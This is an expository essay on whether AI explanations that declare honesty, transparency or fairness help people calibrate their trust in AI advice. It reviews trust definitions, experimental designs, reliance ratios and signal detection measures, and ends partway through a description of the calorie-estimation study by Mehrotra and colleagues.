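# How explanations that express honesty, transparency or fairness affect appropriate trust in AI advice

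## Trust, reliance and the principles an explanation can express

An AI adviser recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Many advisers also explain their recommendations, and researchers have asked whether the wording of an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*. Participants looked at a photograph of a dish, guessed which of four calorie counts was closest, and then saw an AI assistant's choice and explanation. For some participants, the explanation opened with a sentence about the importance of honesty and then admitted doubt about an item on the plate. For others, it opened with fairness and warned of possible bias. The warning for an Indian curry was that everyone who had labelled the ingredients came from a Western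 population and none was listed as a chef. Each participant then chose between the AI's answer and their own, gaining ten points if the choice was right and losing ten if it was wrong.

A sentence like this might help people follow the AI on the plates it gets right and overrule it on the others. Or it might only improve their opinion of the AI, so that they follow it more often whether it is right or wrong. Distinguishing these outcomes requires carefully defined terms.

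### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the observable act of following the AI's advice. This definition of trust goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of why people use automated machines badly, although they called trust an attitude that rests on beliefs. The other standard source, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Belief, attitude and willingness are different states of mind, while reliance is a behavior. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, repeats two questions from earlier work that illustrate the difference well: whether you trust the machine's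 outputs, and whether you would follow its advice.

Trust and reliance usually go together, but they don't have to. In the calorie study, Mehrotra and colleagues point to drivers who trust an automatic gearbox but still change gear by hand because they enjoy it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite example of a driver, Mary, who doubts the accuracy of her new GPS but uses it on an unfamiliar road because some guidance is better than none. Lee and See add that an operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

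A researcher who only counted how often Mary followed the GPS would conclude that she trusted it, and one who only gave her a questionnaire would not learn that she followed it.

### When trust is appropriate

Too much trust and too little can both do harm. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

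Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A person who avoids both errors shows appropriate reliance. Appropriate trust is the corresponding state of mind, in which a person's trust matches how trustworthy the AI is for the task.

Researchers have not used these terms consistently. The 65 papers reviewed by Mehrotra and colleagues use many related terms, most commonly "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance" and "warranted trust". Some papers define appropriate trust as following correct recommendations and ignoring incorrect ones, which is the same as appropriate reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues instead define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about the AI's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. They call it over-trust when the person overestimates the AI's trustworthiness and under-trust when the person underestimates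 it.

Warranted trust must also be caused by the AI's trustworthiness. If a shopper trusts a website because of its polished design, and the site happens to be trustworthy, the trust is appropriate but unwarranted. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes a test for warranted trust, proposed by Jacovi and colleagues, that changes how trustworthy the AI is and checks whether people's trust changes too. This matters for explanations because an AI can produce the same sentence about honesty whether its advice is good or bad.

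Lee and See also distinguish calibration, how well the level of trust matches the machine's capability, from resolution, how closely differences in trust track differences in capability. If the calorie assistant is right about three plates in four, a user who thinks each estimate has a 75% chance of being right has well-calibrated trust in the assistant overall but cannot tell which estimates to overrule.

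Suppose this user follows the assistant on 60% of the plates it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The gap of 20 percentage points is the user's discrimination, or how much more often they follow right advice than wrong advice. If an added sentence about honesty raises the two figures to 80% and 60%, reliance has increased but discrimination is still 20 points. The user's score may well improve, because the assistant guesses better than the user does on average. That would be a real benefit, but it would come from relying more on a good adviser while being no better at spotting its mistakes.

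### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Why would anyone expect a sentence about honesty to affect trust at all? The usual answer comes from Mayer and colleagues, who wrote about trust between people at work. In their model, how far one person trusts another depends partly on a general propensity to trust and partly on three perceptions of the other party:

- **Ability** is the skill to get something done in a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with an important customer.
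- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts.

Their example is an employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague of known integrity may lack the knowledge to help. One with both integrity and knowledge may still feel no attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind but incompetent mentor could harm the employee's career. Perceiving too little integrity, knowledge or kindness in a mentor can be enough to undermine the employee's trust.

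The definition of integrity requires both that a person follow principles and that whoever is judging the person find those principles acceptable. Most people would not credit someone with integrity for faithfully pursuing profit at any cost, because they would not accept that principle. Whether a user sees integrity in an AI adviser therefore depends on how the user views its principles as well as on what the program does.

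The model was developed for the workplace but is now used in research on AI. *Ties of Trust* (2025) traces its use in studies of computer vision and recommender systems, and *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 6 of 18 definitions of trustworthiness for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, explicitly drew on it. The model fits AI imperfectly, because Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, and it is debatable whether people see a calorie estimator that way.

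Lee and See dealt with this by adapting the terms to machines. Ability becomes performance (what the machine does), benevolence becomes purpose (why its designers built it) and integrity becomes process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation). On this reading, a machine can have something like integrity without having a character, as long as the user can understand its method and the method seems able to do the job. A program that displays the statement "I think it is important to be honest" implies that it does have a character. The statement may still be effective, since Lee and See cite evidence that people often react to computers much as they react to other people.

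### Why honesty, transparency and fairness

In the calorie study, Mehrotra and colleagues focused on integrity because many researchers had already studied ability, and because benevolence involves an emotional connection that builds over time, while most dealings with an AI are short. The original model partly supports this choice, since Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the trusting person has learned much about the other's goodwill.

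The three principles came from earlier attempts to measure integrity. Studies of online shops and drones included honesty in their measures, and studies of robots and online recommendation agents included fair dealing and unbiased decisions. Writers on AI often add transparency about how a system decides. Mehrotra and colleagues narrowed each principle to something an AI could express in a paragraph, without claiming to capture everything honesty or fairness means. Each explanation states a commitment to its principle. The honesty explanation also states how sure the AI is, the transparency explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, and the fairness explanation names possible bias or risk in the data or method.

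The narrowing is most noticeable with fairness, which in discussions of AI usually concerns equal treatment of different groups of people but here means being open about bias. The reasoning is that a fair adviser tries to keep bias out and discloses any bias and risk that may remain.

The researchers left out two other common signs of integrity, keeping commitments and being consistent, because both imply a longer relationship and show up in behaviour more than in explanations. An explanation can include a promise, but whether it is kept depends on later behaviour, and judging consistency requires at least two occasions to compare.

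According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge integrity by the consistency of past actions, credible reports from others, a strong sense of justice, and the match between words and deeds. A single explanation provides only words and perhaps a hint of the sense of justice, so users have to get the other evidence elsewhere. Participants in the calorie study had some of that evidence because they saw the correct answer after each of 15 plates. One participant mentioned both the AI's words and its record, remarking that it "mostly talks about being honest" and that, judging by all the rounds, it seemed to be honest.

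### The declaration and the information

Each of these explanations has two ingredients that are easy to run together. One is the declaration of a principle, such as "I think it is important to be honest". The other is the information that follows. In the examples that Mehrotra and colleagues print for the curry, the AI recommends 750 calories every time:

| Explanation | Principle declared | Information about this plate |
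|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Being honest | The AI is unsure about one marked item, because it had little matching training data; overall confidence is 62.5%, which it describes as moderately sure |
| Transparency | Being transparent | The AI found a similar dish in its training data, a curry, but cannot tell which curry; confidence is 62.5% |
| Fairness | Being fair and unbiased | The labellers disagreed about the marked item, came only from Western populations and included no listed chef; confidence is 62.5% |

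Only the right-hand column can help someone decide about this plate. The declaration stays much the same from one plate to the next, so it cannot show which answers are wrong. At most, it raises or lowers trust in all the answers, or makes people read the rest more attentively. The three principles also overlap in practice, since all three explanations in the right-hand column express doubt and give the same confidence figure.

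The study's comparison group saw an explanation with no declaration and less detail. A difference between that group and the others could therefore come from the declaration, the extra detail or both. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to add only the declaration to one group's explanation and only the extra detail to another's.

It also matters who makes a disclosure, meaning a statement of a fact about the adviser that bears on how far to trust it. The disclosure can come from the AI itself or from the interface around it. A chatbot might mention in its reply that a company pays for its recommendations, or the website might print that above the chat window. Liao and Sundar call both trustworthiness cues, a term they use for interface features, documentation and what a conversational AI says. But the two could work differently. An AI can fit its statement to the case at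 hand, whereas a fixed label usually covers every answer. An admission from the AI may also make the AI seem honest. A label is closer to a report from someone else, so any credit for honesty might go to the company that added it.

### Better-judged trust, or just more of it

Explanations could help users decide when to trust an AI, because its reliability varies from case to case and the system has information about this that users cannot see, such as a low confidence score or a gap in the training data. Mehrotra (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reasons that if an AI explains its own trustworthiness, people can adjust their use of it to its strengths and limits. For example, someone who grew up eating Madras curry could read that the labellers were unsure about the marked item and trust their own guess, but might defer to the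 AI on a plate of nachos.

For this to work, the clues have to differ between the AI's right and wrong answers. A confidence score that is just as high on wrong answers as on right ones doesn't help, however honestly the AI reports it. The user also has to read the explanation and weigh it.

Liao and Sundar doubt that users reliably examine what an explanation says. They draw on research into how people judge websites, which found that readers who lack the motivation or ability to examine the content rely on mental short-cuts triggered by surface cues. Such users could take a mention of honesty as a sign of honesty, and those who never consider what a figure like 62.5% implies might still take it as a sign of care. Liao and Sundar also warn that makers can manipulate cues to win undeserved trust. A declaration of principle seems especially easy to misuse in this way, because it takes no effort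 to write and a bad system can display it as easily as a good one. They suggest that the industry favour "expensive" cues, which place some burden on whoever uses them.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, raise a more basic objection. They see trust as a moral relationship that people build over time, and they warn that organisations can adopt ethical principles superficially and claim legitimacy while changing nothing, a practice known as ethics washing. They are criticising corporate and regulatory frameworks, but their concern also applies to sentences in a calorie app. When a program claims to be honest, users lose sight of the people who wrote that claim and chose the data.

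In the calorie study, Mehrotra and colleagues cite work on human advisers by Jodlbauer and Jonas, in which trust in an adviser's integrity explained whether people accepted advice better than trust in competence or benevolence did. This is a good reason to think that integrity matters, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the sceptics also predict that people will accept advice more often, and that is an improvement only when the advice is right. The calorie results support each side in part, since stated trust was highest with the honesty explanation, while appropriate trust was most frequent with the fairness explanation.

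If the hopeful argument is correct, a good explanation should widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, whereas if the sceptics are correct, both rates should rise together. Researchers cannot tell which is correct from an experiment in which the AI never makes a mistake, or from a questionnaire that only measures how much people say they trust it.

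## How studies measure whether trust is appropriate

In most experiments on appropriate reliance, participants answer each question before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers borrowed this procedure, known as the judge-advisor system, from studies of how people take advice from one another. The participant is the judge because they make the final decision.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AIs, a round goes like this:

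1. The participant reads a profile of a person.
2. They choose one of two predictions about that person and rate their confidence from 1 to 7.
3. The AI's prediction appears with an explanation. The participant has to select the features that the AI highlighted, which encourages careful reading.
4. They make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

Comparing the two answers shows whether the participant changed their mind after seeing the advice. The confidence ratings can show smaller effects, such as when a participant keeps their answer but becomes less sure of it because the AI disagrees. The calorie study used the same order.

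Some studies show participants the AI's advice only when it differs from their first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used this design after a pilot in which none of ten students changed an answer that matched the AI's. Skipping the matching advice saves time, but participants learn that any advice they see will differ from their answer, whereas most advisers also confirm answers.

A bigger problem is that answering first can change how people treat the advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people followed wrong advice less often if they had already made a decision. The effect may depend on the explanation, because in the study's own experiment, participants who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs followed wrong advice about as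 often as people who saw an ordinary explanation. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) suspect that their participants rarely switched to the AI's answer partly because they had become attached to their own. Over-reliance may therefore be more common in ordinary use than in these experiments, since few people write down an answer before asking a chatbot.

### Showing the advice at once

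Studies can instead present the question and the advice together and ask for a single decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this design because in many real decisions, people don't make a separate judgment before they see the advice. Each decision has one of four outcomes: the person follows right advice, overrides right advice, follows wrong advice or overrides wrong advice.

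With this design, researchers cannot tell whether the AI's advice influenced participants or they would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a participant ignores the AI and gets 65% of two-choice questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, their answers will match 65% of its right advice and 35% of its wrong advice, so they will seem to be good at telling right advice from wrong.

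Comparisons between groups are safer. If a researcher randomly assigns people to see advice with or without an explanation, both groups should start with about the same knowledge, so a difference in how often they follow the AI probably comes from the explanation. Researchers can also estimate how participants would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues suggest building a model from the answers of people who answered the same questions without help, though they note that this too only approximates real behaviour.

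### Asking people about their trust

Neither design reveals what participants think of the adviser, so researchers usually ask them. After the last question, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7. One was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which is close to what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence. Another was about reliable support, which is closer to ability. An average of the four ratings cannot show which of these perceptions changed. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) therefore combines questionnaires about specific qualities with a single overall rating, to see whether they differ. Participants also reported how likely they were to use the adviser again, as a rough substitute for observing whether they did.

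A questionnaire at the end of a session measures trust only once, while a slider after every question can show trust falling after a mistake and then recovering. Some designs depend on these repeated measurements. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, aimed to show supporting explanations only when a user's trust was low, which was expected to reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance.

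Asking participants questions can reveal beliefs that their behaviour does not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers instructed AI models to make false claims. Even participants who learned to adjust their reliance were unsure whether the false claims came from malicious instructions or honest mistakes. Counting how often they followed the advice would not have shown this uncertainty, which is important to measure if an explanation is supposed to convey integrity.

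But what people say about an adviser poorly predicts whether they will follow it. Participants in one of the same experiments rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet followed it on 61% of the final trials. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI and more willingness to rely on it did follow it more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations changed how often people switched to right advice, but a questionnaire alone would have missed this effect because average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

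Even a rating that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether trust was appropriate, because there is no way to say whether 5 out of 7 is the correct amount of trust in an AI that is right 75% of the time. Asking participants how many of the AI's next ten answers they expect to be right would help, because their replies can be compared directly with the AI's record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* has some evidence that this kind of question works better. In an experiment with human advisers, participants' estimates of how often each adviser erred correlated with the adviser's record, but their ratings of the advisers' reliability did not.

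### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for experiments in which people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

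The ratios leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree. If someone thinks a hotel review is fake, sees that the AI also labelled it fake and keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

The following counts are invented. They describe 100 two-choice decisions with plain advice and the same 100 decisions with an explanation added. The AI is right in 75 of the 100.

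| First answer and advice | Cases | Final answer right, plain advice | Final answer right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 72 |

With plain advice, relative AI reliance is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 12 out of 15, or 80%. With the explanation, both are 60%. The explanation has made people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

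Either ratio is misleading without the other. Someone who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 100% gives the share of cases in which the person abandoned a right answer for wrong advice, which can be compared directly with relative AI reliance. In the invented example, people switched to right advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time when the advice was plain, and 60% and 40% of the time when it came with the explanation. The gap is 20 percentage points with and without the explanation, even though three more final answers were right with it.

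Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that influenced it most. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without the highlights and 38.87% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.87% without them and 69.45% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers concluded that the highlights reduced under-reliance and did not simply make people follow the AI more.

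Without the highlights, participants barely distinguished right advice from wrong, switching to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28%. With the highlights, the rates were 39% and 31%. The change is promising, but the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the task was so hard that people's unaided accuracy was about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

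Other explanations have raised one ratio and lowered the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone. However, people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise: the first difference could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the second from 1.0% to 24.6%.

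### When more reliance looks like better reliance

Many studies report only the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately. This score depends heavily on how often the AI is right.

Consider someone who follows advice blindly, with no idea which of it is right. If the AI is right with probability p and they follow a share a of its advice, Schoeffer and colleagues show that the expected share of appropriate decisions is

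a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

The first term is the share of cases in which the person follows right advice, and the second is the share in which they reject wrong advice. If the AI is right 75% of the time and the person follows 60% of its advice, whether right or wrong, the terms are 45% and 10%, for a total of 55%. If the person follows 80%, the terms are 60% and 5%, and the total rises to 65%.

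| Share of advice followed blindly | Appropriate decisions if the AI is right 75% of the time | Appropriate decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 100% | 75% | 50% |

An explanation could raise the score by ten points just by making people follow more of the AI's advice. If the AI were right only 50% of the time, there would be no gain, because each extra piece of advice people followed would be as likely to be wrong as right. If the AI were usually wrong, following more of its advice would lower the score.

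Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme example with an AI that is right 70% of the time. At first, people follow half its advice at random and make the right decision half the time. One explanation makes them more cautious, and they follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With another, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is also correct. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, although people reject all of the wrong advice with the first explanation and follow all of it with the second.

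The overall rate at which people follow AI advice is also a poor measure of appropriate trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more with some types of explanation than with others, but their accuracy did not change. It was more informative to separate the decisions where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

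Researchers can avoid rewarding blind trust by choosing questions so that the AI is right exactly half the time. Schemmer and colleagues did this by showing equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts from an AI that was 86% accurate on the full set of reviews. Advice with highlights improved accuracy by 2.45 points over people's first answers, while plain advice lowered it by 1.56 points. This is encouraging because blind following could not have produced the gain. The disadvantage of this method is that participants dealt with a much less accurate AI than the one the researchers had built.

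Some researchers would question whether blind following is always a failure. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Wang and others, who considered it appropriate for a human who is right half the time always to rely on a machine that is 99% reliable. This seems correct if the machine's errors are random, because no one could learn to spot them. If the errors have a pattern, a person who knows it can do better than the machine. For such cases, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither version of the invented example meets this standard, since 69 and 72 right answers are both fewer than the AI's 75.

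### Separating discrimination from willingness to follow

Researchers can measure these two things separately with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, such as a faint tone in a hiss. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs from an AI.

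For advice, the hit rate is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right advice tends to give a stronger impression, but impressions vary, so some wrong advice seems better than some right advice. The person follows advice when their impression of it is above a certain threshold.

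The sensitivity index, d′, measures how far apart the average impressions of right and wrong advice are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A person who follows 60% of all advice blindly has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 60%, so d′ is zero. If they follow 80% blindly, d′ is still zero. A second number, c, describes the threshold:

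c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

It is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

In the invented decisions above, counting only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, plain advice gave a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so d′ is 0.59 and c is 0.55. With the explanation, the rates were 60% and 40%, so d′ is 0.51 and c is zero. People were much more willing to accept advice with the explanation, but no better at judging it. d′ fell slightly because it is calculated from distances along a bell curve, where the step from 20% to 40% is longer than the step from 40% to 60%. A difference that small would mean little in a real experiment.

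Small samples can make z infinite. For example, a participant who sees four pieces of wrong advice and follows none has a false-alarm rate of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends a standard correction that adds one half to the count and one to the total, so zero out of four becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. The paper also shows that people should use a stricter threshold for accepting advice when errors are common or missing them has serious consequences, and a more lenient one when false suspicion has serious consequences. Over-reliance then means using a threshold that is too lenient for the situation.

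*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to analyse ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. The AIs were right 77% of the time. People who disagreed with an AI that was right adopted its answer in only 34% of cases, while those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer in 80%. Treated as a single hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, these figures give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were weak at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were also reluctant to change their minds. They could have made more right decisions just by accepting more advice.

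Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions in which the AI gave explanations. Berger and colleagues found that these explanations did not consistently improve discrimination or change people's willingness to accept advice.

### An experiment with used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) give a real example, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, of a score that rose without better discrimination between right and wrong advice. They asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. Participants saw photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1 together and made a single decision. The AI was right on 75% of trials.

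The researchers had asked the AI for three verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from everything together. Participants saw one of four interfaces, which showed either only the overall verdict or all three, with or without explanations. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Interface | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Appropriate reliance | d′ |
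|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| Three verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| Three verdicts, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

Appropriate reliance, here the share of right final decisions, rose by 5.1 points from the simplest interface to the fullest. Most of the gain came from participants following the AI's advice more often, 74.1% of the time with the fullest interface compared with 64.9% with the simplest. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, 9.2 points of extra blind agreement with an AI that is right 75% of the time would add 4.6 points to the score. The small rise in d′ accounts for the rest, and it could easily be chance, because each interface produced only about 240 decisions on wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the explanations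 or the extra verdicts affected participants' responses to right and wrong advice differently.

The explanations significantly raised appropriate reliance, the main measure, as the researchers had predicted before the experiment. The effect of showing three verdicts fell just short of significance. But the explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more often, which is visible only when the results for right and wrong advice are separated. The AI alone scored 75%, so people would have scored even higher if they had agreed with it every time.

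Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict without giving people any new evidence about the car. They also found that participants were reassured when the AI's verdicts based on the photograph and the specification agreed, even though the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether these verdicts agreed or not. Showing people verdicts that agreed raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them verdicts that conflicted made almost no difference.

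The experiment may understate what people can learn to do. Participants never found out whether they were right, so they could not learn which signs were useful, and their pay did not depend on how well they did. In everyday use, conflicting verdicts might also be a real warning sign, but the design ruled that out.

### Different definitions and mixed results

Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of what counts as appropriate:

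- The traditional view, in ten studies, looks only at the advice and the final decision. Any wrong decision after wrong advice is over-reliance.
- The appropriateness view, also in ten, is that of Schemmer and colleagues and considers only cases where the first answer and the advice differed.
- The dominance view, in two, asks whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse, and has a category for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

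The choice of measure can greatly change the result. In the invented example with plain advice, the AI was wrong 25 times, and people ended up with its wrong answer in 13 of those cases. The traditional view therefore puts over-reliance at 52%. But in ten of the 13, people had already chosen that answer themselves. The appropriateness view excludes those ten, so people switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3 of 15 cases, or 20%. The calorie study uses yet another definition of appropriate trust, with five categories.

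Among these studies, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention or condition had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five in which the effect was negative and six in which it was unclear. The methods that helped include second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. Those with no clear effect include explanations based on examples or highlighted features, and showing the AI's uncertainty. The negative results include circumstances such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI, so the counts don't measure the effect of explanations alone.

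Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for an answer before they saw the AI's advice and a final answer afterward. Four showed the advice from the start, and some studies did both. Seven studies simulated the AI. Almost all the tasks had a fixed correct answer, unlike many questions that people ask chatbots. Most studies measured reliance in a single session.

Twenty of the studies also relied on novices, often crowd workers with no particular knowledge of the task. Experts might use explanations better because they have more knowledge to check them against, though the evidence for this is not strong so far. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between people who were good at a task and people who were bad at it, either in how well they told right advice from wrong or in how readily they accepted advice. In a dataset of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, the doctors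 were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

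## The calorie experiment comparing honesty, transparency and fairness

The calorie study by Mehrotra and colleagues tests explanations that state a principle and give information about the answer. For every question, it records whom participants believed and whom they chose. Its main finding is that participants showed appropriate trust more often when the AI warned them of possible bias. But the published figures suggest that these warnings hardly improved participants' choices. The study counts trust as appropriate only if a participant's stated belief agrees with their choice, and most of the increase came from the two agreeing more often.

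### Participants and procedure

The researchers recruited 182 people, 121 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and 61 through a student mailing list. They excluded 19 who failed attention checks and three who rushed through in eight minutes. Of those three, one always picked the AI and two always picked themselves. The remaining 160, whose average age was under 24, formed four groups of 40. Each group saw one type of explanation for all 15 dishes.

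A round had five steps:

1. Participants looked at the photograph, rated from 1 to 10 how accurately they could estimate the calories, and guessed one of four options.
2. The AI's choice appeared with an explanation and a list of ingredients. Participants could tick a box if they thought the AI could estimate the calories better than they could.
3. They picked either themselves or the AI to give the final answer.
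4. They rated how comfortable they were with the decision and how helpful the explanation was.
5. They saw the right answer and could move a slider that ran from 0 (complete distrust of the AI) to 100 (complete trust). The slider started at 50 and kept its position from one round to the next.

Participants won or lost ten points on each answer. The top three scorers qualified for a €15 voucher, and nobody saw the rankings until the end.

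The dishes came from many countries because people are often good at judging their own cuisine but rarely all cuisines. Participants therefore had some knowledge to help them decide when to overrule the AI. In a pilot, an American participant often relied on the AI for a dish from Myanmar, and an Asian participant did the same for a Mexican dish.

The AI, a commercial food-recognition model, was right on 11 of the 15 dishes (73%), close to its usual accuracy of 72%. The researchers randomised the dishes, but the AI's mistakes always came in rounds 5, 8, 12 and 13, so everyone saw it succeed four times before it first failed.

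### The four explanations

Two computer scientists and a cognitive scientist wrote the explanations, and each text went through three rounds of revision. These samples come from the explanations for the curry:

| Explanation | Average length | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 words | "I would tick option 750 based on the identified ingredients" |
| Honesty | 125 words | "This confidence level means I am moderately sure about my answer" |
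| Transparency | 128 words | "I found a similar dish based on my training data" |
| Fairness | 130 words | "there is no clear pattern among human annotators of this image" |

The baseline group also saw an explanation, which named the source of the nutritional data, gave the calorie total and stated the AI's choice. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would have behaved without an explanation. One chart in Mehrotra's dissertation labels this group "Ability", which fits because the text only covers what the AI could identify and add up.

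The three longer explanations differ in content as well as in the principle they express. Only the honesty explanation includes guidance on how to interpret the confidence figure. The transparency explanation is the only one with a picture, which sorts possible matches for the dish into best, good and unsure. Some participants found this hard to follow, and one complained of "too much of information for me". The fairness explanation gives the most detail about possible sources of error, and for some dishes it includes a warning that the final answer might be biased.

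Three people in the pilot correctly identified the principle behind the explanations they had seen. But the study did not measure whether the 160 main participants thought the AI was honest, transparent or fair, or had integrity. It can show that one explanation led to more trust than another, but not that perceived integrity was the reason.

The exact wording is also slightly uncertain. *Building Appropriate Trust in AI* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2023), a poster paper on the same experiment, gives different versions of all four texts, with the same average lengths. Its honesty explanation begins "I believe that honesty is crucial". The differences are small, but they matter to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

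### How the study defines appropriate trust

Mehrotra and colleagues combine three facts about each round: who was better at the task, who the participant believed was better, and who they picked.

Whoever's guess was closer to the right answer counts as better on that dish, or more trustworthy. If the participant and the AI guessed the same option, they count as equal. Let W(AI) and W(person) stand for how well each did, T for the participant's trust in the AI, and B for the participant's belief in their own ability. Trust is appropriate if

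T > B, W(AI) ≥ W(person), and the participant picks the AI,

or if

T < B, W(person) ≥ W(AI), and the participant picks themselves.

In practice, a ticked box counts as T > B and an empty box as T < B.

Every other combination falls into one of four categories. Suppose the options are 25, 66, 97 and 143 calories, the right answer is 97, and the participant guesses 66.

| AI's guess | Box | Participant picks | Category |
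|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Ticked | The AI | Appropriate trust |
| 97 | Empty | Themselves | Under-trust |
| 97 | Empty | The AI | Inconsistency with a good outcome |
| 97 | Ticked | Themselves | Inconsistency with a bad outcome |
| 143 | Ticked | The AI | Over-trust |

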